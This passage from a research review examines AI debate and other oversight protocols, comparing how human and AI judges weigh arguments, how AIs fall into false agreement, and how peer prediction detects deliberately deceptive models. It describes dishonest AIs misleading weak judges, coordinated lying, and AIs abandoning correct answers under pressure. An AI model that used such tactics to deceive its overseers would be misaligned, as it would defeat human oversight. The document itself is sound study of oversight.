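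The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is different if the baseline is judging the solution alone. Without any arguments, it rejected many correct solutions that it could not have found itself. One critique raised its approval rate by 33 points for correct solutions and by 8.5 points for wrong ones, so its gain over that baseline came from approving more correct solutions.

Many mistakes also go undetected. About 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions were wrong, and its critic endorsed about half of the wrong ones. After a full debate, Claude Opus 4.5 still approved nearly half of them. When critics miss an error, they have usually accepted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the solution follows it. They invent faults less often, objecting to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of coding debates. The coding rate is probably higher because a false account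 of what a program does can convince a critic that never runs it.

### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

Elasky and colleagues later added olympiad mathematics problems for the Qwen and gpt-oss pairings. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
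| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

gpt-oss-20B, which gained almost nothing from debate on code, gains 6.4 points over consultancy here. But it scores just as well when it sees only the solution. The consultant's speeches made it worse, and debate only undid the damage. Qwen3.5-35B is the only one of the three that does better after a debate than with the solution alone.

Whether debate helps Qwen3.5-35B or gpt-oss-20B more also depends on the measure. Compared with consultancy, debate raises macro-F1 more for Qwen3.5-35B (15.5 points against 6.4) but accuracy more for gpt-oss-20B (5.0 points against 2.5). Accuracy counts all errors equally, while macro-F1 gives extra weight to errors on the rarer class.

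Mathematics also shows a problem with grading only final answers. In trial debates, models often reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so a critic who correctly objected to a step could still be wrong about the answer. Long research plans and experimental designs, where oversight is most needed, may have no final answer to grade, and Elasky and colleagues have not tested debate on them.

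They also haven't trained any model on the judges' verdicts. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 called the design "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree. That freedom makes open consultancy a fair baseline, but it doesn't show what happens if the critic tries to mislead the judge. A judge that mostly follows its critic does well only if the critic is both honest and better informed.

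## Cooperative protocols that ask less of the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it spots mistakes better than the judge does. Even then, the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic. Cooperative protocols leave more of that decision to the AIs. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues let two AIs change their answers as they talk, so the judge usually receives one agreed answer instead of two competing ones. The idea comes from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute without ruling on it.

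### How the AIs settle a dispute

Two different AIs first answer the same multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says whose case is stronger on each. This is meant to isolate the crux, the premise, step or smaller question that the disagreement depends on. Each AI then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and gives its confidence as low, medium or high. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. The judge reads both final positions and picks an answer, and may reject an answer that the AIs agree on.

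In one session, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and to say which of five values appears along the way. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. The AIs swapped answers in the first turn and swapped back in the second. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the omission, and GPT-4o switched to 3/7 before it could read that objection. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer. It also chose 3/7 after a debate and after double consultancy, and was wrong only when it answered alone.

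A session can end with the AIs agreeing on the right answer (truth consensus), agreeing on a wrong one (an agreement trap), or still disagreeing after the last turn (disagreement collapse). The number puzzle nearly ended in an agreement trap. If GPT-4o had kept its answer of 6 in the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 switched from the right answer to 6, the session would have ended with both agreeing on 6.

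### Why the judge's ability almost drops out

Let *T* be the probability that the AIs agree on the right answer, *D* the probability that they never agree, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right answer when they don't. If the judge accepts every agreed answer and otherwise picks one of the two on offer, its accuracy is

*T* + *Dq*

Jiang and colleagues add small error terms for judges who occasionally do something else. Only *q* depends on the judge's ability, and in their experiments *D* was just 0.5% for one pair of AIs and 4% for the other. Even at 4%, replacing a judge who tosses a coin with a perfect judge would raise accuracy by only 2 points. In a debate neither AI may change its answer, so *T* is 0, *D* is 1, and accuracy equals *q*. The same replacement would add 50 points, so debate depends much more on the judge.

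However, this result assumes that the judge accepts agreed answers. The formula counts every agreement trap as a loss, although a judge who could recognise a false agreement would avoid some of these losses. The result therefore shows that a judge's ability matters little if the judge defers, which is true of any protocol.

Another theorem shows that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate if the judge is sufficiently weak and both AIs are honest, follow their instructions and are "reasonably calibrated". In the proof, β measures calibration as the average squared difference between an AI's confidence in the correct answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Under these conditions, both AIs end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. A very weak judge is right in about half of debates, so the guarantee is useful only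 if β is below 1/16.

That condition is demanding because the AIs have to be right almost always. An AI that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its β is 0.24. Jiang and colleagues also converted "high" confidence to 75% and "low" to 25%, so the best possible score on their scale is 0.0625. The measured scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when an AI chose the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it chose the wrong one. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for these AIs, and the case for the protocol rests on the experiments.

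### Accuracy with weak judges

Jiang and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They drew questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). They kept 620 questions on which the two paired AIs disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each AI spent five rounds defending its original answer.

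Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after double consultancy and 49.2% after debate. Alone, they were right only 19.6% of the time, partly because they had to choose among all the options. Debate did no better than picking at random between the two AIs' answers, which would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of AIs, benchmark and judge, and eight of those wins were statistically significant.

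Disagreement resolution did not always beat a single AI answering alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, below both double consultancy (59.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 alone (64.4%) on the same questions. The worst results came on Humanity's Last Exam, where judges were right about 38% of the time after this pair's discussions, compared with about 57% after double consultancy. With the other pair, disagreement resolution scored 67.6%, above both double consultancy (54.6%) and Kimi K2 Thinking alone (64.9%).

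An overseer may not know which AI is better, so for a second test Jiang and colleagues dropped questions at random until each AI was right about half the time. Always trusting the same AI would then score about 50%. Averaged over benchmarks and judges, disagreement resolution scored 54% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and 63.5% with the other pair, while debate scored about 42% with both pairs. Disagreement resolution therefore moves the AIs towards the truth on average, though only slightly for the first pair.

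### Whether debate gains more from a better judge

To study judge strength, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 points with the middle judges and 2.8 points with the strongest.

The ranking is weakly supported. It covers only the debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges hardly differed in unaided ability on the other pair's questions. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the two main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, scored 24.6% and 26.2%. A judge's rank can also change between benchmarks, so the "weakest judge" is not always the same model.

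The trend is clearer when the results are grouped by judge model. With the same pair of AIs, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 7.3 points with Gemma 3 4B as the judge and 1.3 points with GPT-4o-mini. If the published averages for the three ranks weight the benchmarks equally, GPT-4 must have done about 9 points better with debate than with disagreement resolution. This supports the claim that debate relies more on the judge.

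But it doesn't show that debate and judge strength are complements. Accuracy after disagreement resolution barely depends on the judge, so debate will catch up with it whenever better judges are more accurate after debates. The same would be true of double consultancy, or of any protocol that requires the judge to weigh arguments. To find out whether rebuttal helps better judges more, we need to compare debate with double consultancy. This table averages the results for both pairs of AIs and all three benchmarks.

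| Judge | Alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Debate minus double consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 62.2% | −7.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.3% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | −7.8 points |

GPT-4o-mini makes better use of arguments than Gemma 3 4B. It is about 5 points more accurate after either debate or double consultancy, so debate trails double consultancy by about the same amount with both judges. After disagreement resolution, the judges' accuracy differs by only 0.2 points.

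In these figures, debate's gain over double consultancy does not grow with the strength of the judge, but this is only weak evidence that it never does. The two judges have almost equal unaided accuracy, and the difference between their gains has a typical error of about 4 points. The comparison also varies by benchmark. Relative to double consultancy, debate does better under GPT-4o-mini on GPQA and SuperGPQA, and better under Gemma 3 4B on Humanity's Last Exam. Double consultancy results for GPT-4 would be a better test, but Jiang and colleagues do not report them.

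### When the AIs agree on the wrong answer

GPT-4o-mini had instructions to check the AIs' shared reasoning and could overrule them, but it accepted their agreed answer in 363 of 365 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and in all 242 sessions with the other pair. It was therefore close to the always-believing judge that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warned about.

Together with the accuracy figures, these acceptance rates imply that agreement traps were common: about 40% of the agreements between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong, as were about 30% of those between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In every case, one AI had started with the right answer. A judge who caught half of the false agreements without rejecting any true ones would have gained 15 to 20 points of accuracy. The judge's ability could therefore matter a great deal in this protocol if the judge used it.

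Jiang and colleagues report how often each AI kept or changed a right or wrong answer, which helps to explain the false agreements. One can calculate from these figures how often each AI gave up its answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| AI | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

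GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer less often but was hardly better at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, which is consistent with its pair's better results.

False agreement is common in other protocols too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different AIs exchange views over four rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which the AIs initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Majority pressure is part of the cause when there are three AIs. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds that groups usually settle on the answer most members held at the start, even when it is wrong. Two AIs have no majority, so they must reach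 false agreement for other reasons.

Teams of identical models can lose correct answers that a member already had. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of a team of small Ministral models found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, but the team's final answer was right for only 20.7%. The judge also sees only a model's stated agreement, which may not mean the model was persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had dropped a correct answer to join a majority, and found that they still represented the premise behind the correct answer. However, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) finds that when another AI has the right answer, switches that correct a mistake outnumber switches that introduce one.

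Wang and colleagues propose sending doubtful agreements between AIs to a person. Each AI gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these and keeps every option above a cut-off. They set the cut-off using questions with known answers, so that the system keeps the correct option about 95% of the time. If more than one option remains, a person decides. This flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. In law, the version that could stop early settled only 6.2% of questions without a person. Flagging agreements with an average probability below 95% worked almost as well. Both methods send the person the questions on which the AIs are least certain, so a weak judge would again be deciding the hard cases.

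### Cooperating without having to agree

AIs can also cooperate without settling on a single answer. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of AIs check GPT-4's responses for mistakes. The AIs had to supply evidence their partner had missed, admit weaknesses in their own claims and accept their partner's correct points. Software checked their quotations. The AIs didn't have to agree, and the judge saw any remaining disagreement.

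Chen and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives reward the wrong behaviour. In the worst case, debaters rewarded for winning make speeches that give the judge no information about the truth. AIs rewarded for agreeing drop the disagreements that would have been most informative to the judge. In the paper's experiments, a strong AI working towards consensus with a weaker one often gave up its correct verdict.

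In one reported comparison, swapping the judge changed the cooperative protocol's score by 0.03 points and the competitive protocol's by 22.88. The score is F2, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards catching mistakes more than avoiding false alarms. The difference between the two changes was smaller over ten repeated runs in which GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B swapped roles and one of them also served as judge. The cooperative protocol scored 83.5 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 83.1 with Llama, while the competitive protocol scored 62.1 and 71.0.

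However, the two judges were similarly good at finding mistakes alone (81.0 and 77.3), and the better one did worse in the competitive debates. The experiment therefore shows that competitive debate is sensitive to which model judges it and in what position, but it provides little evidence about judge strength. The judge was also one of the two debating models, so it was not a weak overseer. Cooperation beat the better of the two models alone by only 2.6 and 2.1 points, and beat consensus-seeking by about 1 point.

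### Relying on honest AIs instead of a strong judge

Protocols that need less from the judge depend more on how the AIs behave. A dishonest AI seems to be a bigger threat to disagreement resolution than to debate, though Jiang and colleagues say a fundamentally dishonest AI would threaten both alike. In a debate, the honest AI can't drop its answer, so the judge always hears the case for it. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest AI only has to hold its position until the honest one gives in. GPT-4o gave up right answers 86% of the time, so the honest AI might give in quickly, and the judge would then see two AIs in agreement.

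Their experiments don't test this, because none of the AIs was trying to lead the other to a wrong answer. The researchers made the AIs more persuasive by choosing each message from up to four drafts, and in separate runs told them to be more or less eager to agree. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 71.4%.

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty without a strong judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a small model estimate how likely one AI's answer is, before and after it reads another AI's answer to the same question. If A is the answer being scored and B is the other AI's answer, the score for A is

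log Pr(B | A) − log Pr(B)

If reading answer A raises the probability the small model assigns to answer B from 0.2 to 0.4, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. The small model doesn't need to judge which answer is right. The method relies on the idea that an informed, honest answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes, more than a false or empty one does.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to deceive, then retrained it using these scores. Retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the scores came from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. Direct ratings of the answers by a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, direct ratings were worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction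 got better at identifying deceptive models as the size gap grew, and still worked when they were more than 100 times larger than the model scoring them.

By this measure, a weaker overseer is an advantage, though one would expect the opposite if the overseer had to follow the arguments. But the guarantee holds only if the AIs share the same background beliefs or form a large and varied group, and it covers only the case where one AI lies while the others are honest. AIs that coordinated their lies could predict one another's answers very well, and Qiu and colleagues leave that problem largely unsolved.

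## Judges' starting beliefs, and human judges compared with AI judges

Unaided accuracy, the usual measure of judge strength, covers only what a judge knows. It doesn't measure how well the judge weighs arguments or how easily the judge is misled, and these may not match the judge's knowledge. Elasky and colleagues point to the same distinction when they conclude that judges have to treat a critic's speeches as claims to verify.

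Comparing a judge's answers before and after a debate shows what share of wrong first answers the judge corrects and what share of right ones the judge gives up. These rates resemble uptake and misdirection, but the judge may have only guessed a right first answer or firmly believed a wrong one.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments. One statement in each pair is true, and the other fits a broader false belief. For example, people who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft are likely to accept that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned such flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words.

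The judges were online workers, and about half of them held the broad false belief. Each chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. But the debate group had started 10 points lower, and its final lead of 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

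In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people hold stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources and took questions from the judges. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

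The published figures from both studies show how often people changed their minds in each direction.

| Study | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |

Neither study found that people corrected a larger share of their mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate did better because people gave up fewer right answers, and this advantage should grow with the judge's knowledge.

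### Whether the starting belief matters

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 points among sceptics. However, debate raised accuracy over people's first answers by almost the same amount in the two groups, 6.9 and 7.0 points. Debate's advantage differed because consultancy lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the mainstream group and raised it by 5 points among sceptics. When a consultant argued against a right answer, people in the mainstream group abandoned it 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. The difference between the groups in debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

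In Carro and colleagues' debates, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false broad belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the true one. The misinformed group gained more because it had twice as many mistakes to correct. It corrected 36% of them, and the other group corrected 33% of its own, so the two groups used the arguments about equally well.

These beliefs may also have been weak. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people in the debate group began with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100. To test whether debate also changed the broad belief, the researchers asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

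### Eight AI judges and the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI judges, first without giving them any beliefs. This table compares human judges with the five AI judges whose changes of mind they report in full.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
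| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

People gained the most, but they had by far the most mistakes to correct. A judge who started at people's 41.3% accuracy and changed its mind at GPT-4o's rates would finish at 56%, almost the same as people did. If people had started at GPT-4o's 86.4% and kept their own rates, they would have dropped to about 82%. At people's rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 77%. So GPT-4o seems to use arguments about as well as people do, and much of the difference in their gains comes from people having more mistakes to correct.

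This comparison is rough because the AI judges made only 14 to 30 mistakes each. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong may also be unusually hard or badly worded, and no experts had checked the statements. People were also often close to guessing, which would probably make them change their minds more easily than the models.

Headroom can't explain why GPT-5.2 gained and Claude Sonnet 4 lost, since they started at almost the same accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected fewer mistakes and gave up far more right answers. Headroom also can't explain why the three small open models lost accuracy, since they had more mistakes to correct than GPT-5.2. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B fell to about chance. Of the three, only Gemma 3 4B's drop was statistically significant.

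Much of these small models' loss of accuracy depended on which argument they read first. A judge with this bias can know a fair amount and still be nearly useless for deciding a debate. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people and AI judges were about equally accurate after debates. People were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to imitate particular participants, using their age, politics and views on COVID-19, and let the debaters see these profiles. But the profiles didn't make it a better substitute for those participants, since it agreed with their verdicts only 66% of the time after a debate, compared with 68% without a profile.

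### Planting beliefs in AI judges

If people gained more only because they started lower, AI judges that start near 50% should gain about as much. Carro and colleagues' steered judges allow a test of this, because telling each model to hold either the true or the false broad belief brought its average starting accuracy close to 50%.

| Judge | True belief | False belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
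| People (their own beliefs) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among the AI judges, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly on average, by 10 and 7 points respectively, compared with 16 points for people. At first sight, people seem to use arguments better than AI judges do.

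However, besides assigning a starting belief, the steering instructions told judges to answer from that belief and the arguments, not their general knowledge. A judge could still change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory, so its verdict may partly reflect obedience to them.

GPT-5.2's results suggest that a judge's starting belief affects whether debate helps. When assigned the true belief, it corrected 26 of its 27 mistakes, but when assigned the false belief, it gave up 28 of its 33 right answers after reading the same debates. The debaters had to base their case for each statement on the broad belief behind it, so the judge could also tell from the debate which statement matched its assigned belief, and GPT-5.2 probably used the arguments this way. The human judges were not told to defend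 their beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also planted beliefs in the small open models by giving them invented personas, altering their internal activity, and combining these methods with the instructions. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy with any of these methods, and average accuracy losses ranged from 8 to 11 points.

The steered judges' results are therefore little evidence that people use arguments better than AI judges do. The unsteered results suggest that people use arguments better than Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models, roughly as well as GPT-4o, and probably less well than GPT-5.2. A better test would use questions that unsteered models get wrong about half the time.

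### Confidence before and after a debate

Judges who are unsure of their first answer seem to gain more from debate. Rahman and colleagues grouped sessions by the judge's starting confidence. Going by their published rates, debate raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points when confidence was low, 11 when it was moderate and 1 when it was high. Confident judges started with fewer mistakes and corrected only 33% of them, while judges with low confidence corrected 62%.

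The confident answers were also more accurate initially (about 70% against 57%), so this looks like a case of substitutes. But the same person can be sure about one claim and unsure about another, so the pattern may reflect differences between claims as much as between judges. Also, only about 60 debates were low-confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, less confident people gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

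Judges' confidence after a debate can help identify the more reliable verdicts. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but they were that confident in only 28% of verdicts. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

Rahman and colleagues measured this problem with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was barely informative after a debate and misleading after a consultancy. They were overconfident in both cases. Khan and colleagues, however, found that human judges were slightly underconfident when the debates were about a hidden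 text.

AI judges' confidence was less useful. Gemma 3 4B's average confidence stayed above 93 in every condition, even when most of its verdicts were wrong. Steered copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were more confident in answers that matched the assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

Knowing which answer the AI prefers may also bias judges. Recchia and colleagues studied this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and its accuracy was 75%. Half also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

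The list did not help people, who were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, because people may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it.

A smaller experiment with 192 people resembled debate more closely. All of them could question GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides moved less towards the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Recchia and colleagues stress that they did not test debates with several rounds, so their results provide little evidence about more elaborate protocols.

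### Whether more skilled people gain more

No published study seems to have ranked human judges by skill or training and then compared how much judges at each level gained from debate. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges only by the verdicts those judges gave in debates.

Test scores and relevant experience are poor predictors of who judges well. In Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment, accuracy was weakly correlated with scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and formal logic (0.15), but not with scores on two other reasoning tests. In the main experiment, experience in law, medicine or invented languages made no significant difference. What people look for in the arguments may be a better predictor. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain their verdicts in debates about detective stories. Those who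 focused on physical evidence had been right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

The closest evidence on highly skilled people comes from ten other people who answered Recchia and colleagues' 48 questions using web searches but no AI. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4 to 6. The best two scored 90% and 88%, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The worst two scored 50% and 58%, less than almost all of those 106.

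One explanation is that people who see the AI's answer end up near the AI's own accuracy, which helps weak judges and holds back strong ones. The AI's advice would then substitute for the judge's skill. But ten people is a very small sample, the researchers recruited them separately, and reading one AI's answer is different from judging a debate.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' verdicts might seem an easy way to make a stronger judge. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

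3*p*² − 2*p*³

With the accuracies from Carro and colleagues' debates, the majority would be right 37% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. That is a gain of 24 points, compared with 16 for an individual judge, although nobody uses the arguments any better. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so a debate that raises the members' accuracy from below 50% to above it looks especially effective.

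Carro and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, a gain of 19.4 points, while the individual members gained 13.0 points. Giving more weight to confident members raised group accuracy by about 3 points both before and after the debate, to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted groups were therefore slightly stronger judges, but they gained no more from debate.

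In a separate experiment, discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Larger AI panels did not help either. When steered copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, the majority was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, which is not a significant difference. Three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when most members held the true belief and 12.1% when most held the false one, so extra copies can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Requiring three copies to agree on an answer reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

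Panels of different AI models did better. After discussing the debate, a mixed panel of seven judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels. Pooling verdicts can therefore replace a stronger judge only when the panel's members are usually right and tend to make different mistakes.

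## The minimum strength a judge needs, in theory and in scaling studies

Judges on a panel still need some ability, but the theory behind debate suggests a little can be enough. Irving and colleagues argue that two strong debaters can narrow a very hard question to one small step, and that the judge only needs to be able to check that step.

### From checking answers to judging debates

The argument uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sorting a list is an example. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. For example, a computer can quickly check a completed sudoku grid, even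 a large one that took a long time to fill in.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, *H*, and ask which questions it can answer with different kinds of help. Alone, *H* can answer questions in P. If an AI shows it solutions to check, *H* can answer questions in NP. This second case corresponds to a person rewarding a single AI for checkable answers.

Now suppose a second AI can reply. Alice makes a statement *x* about the question *q*, Bob answers with *y*, and *H* decides who is right. Alice can win if she has a statement that *H* accepts whatever Bob says:

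∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". More exchanges add more of these symbols and let the same kind of judge settle more questions. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

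In the board game Go, for example, a beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two professionals play the game out from that move, the beginner can count the score at the end.

The theorem guarantees that for any problem in PSPACE, one can design a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debaters will reach the right answer. It doesn't guarantee that a given judge will be good enough, and anyone using debate in practice has to work with the people or models available. Irving and colleagues also call the result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

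### A debate that ends in one small check

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges the half she is lying about. They repeat this until only one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
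|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then checks whether 15 is prime. Because 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. If she had given the true count of six and split it honestly, every count Bob could challenge would have been true, and he would have lost.

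Doubling the range adds only one round. A dispute about the primes below 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) takes 20 rounds, and the judge still only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime.

This implies a threshold: the judge must be able to tell whether a single number is prime. A judge who can't do that has to guess, so the debate is no better than a coin toss. A judge who can gets the right answer every time, even if they could never count the primes up to a million, because the debaters divide the problem until only one number is left to test. Being a better judge than that doesn't improve accuracy further, and the gain over answering alone eventually disappears for a judge who can do the whole count unaided.

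Prime counting suits this method unusually well because every dispute ends in a fact the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. A similar method can settle disputes about a long simulation by narrowing them to a single step, but only if the simulation involves no randomness. Public policy questions are harder to settle this way because there may be no agreed way to divide them and no final fact to check.

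### How much the judge has to read

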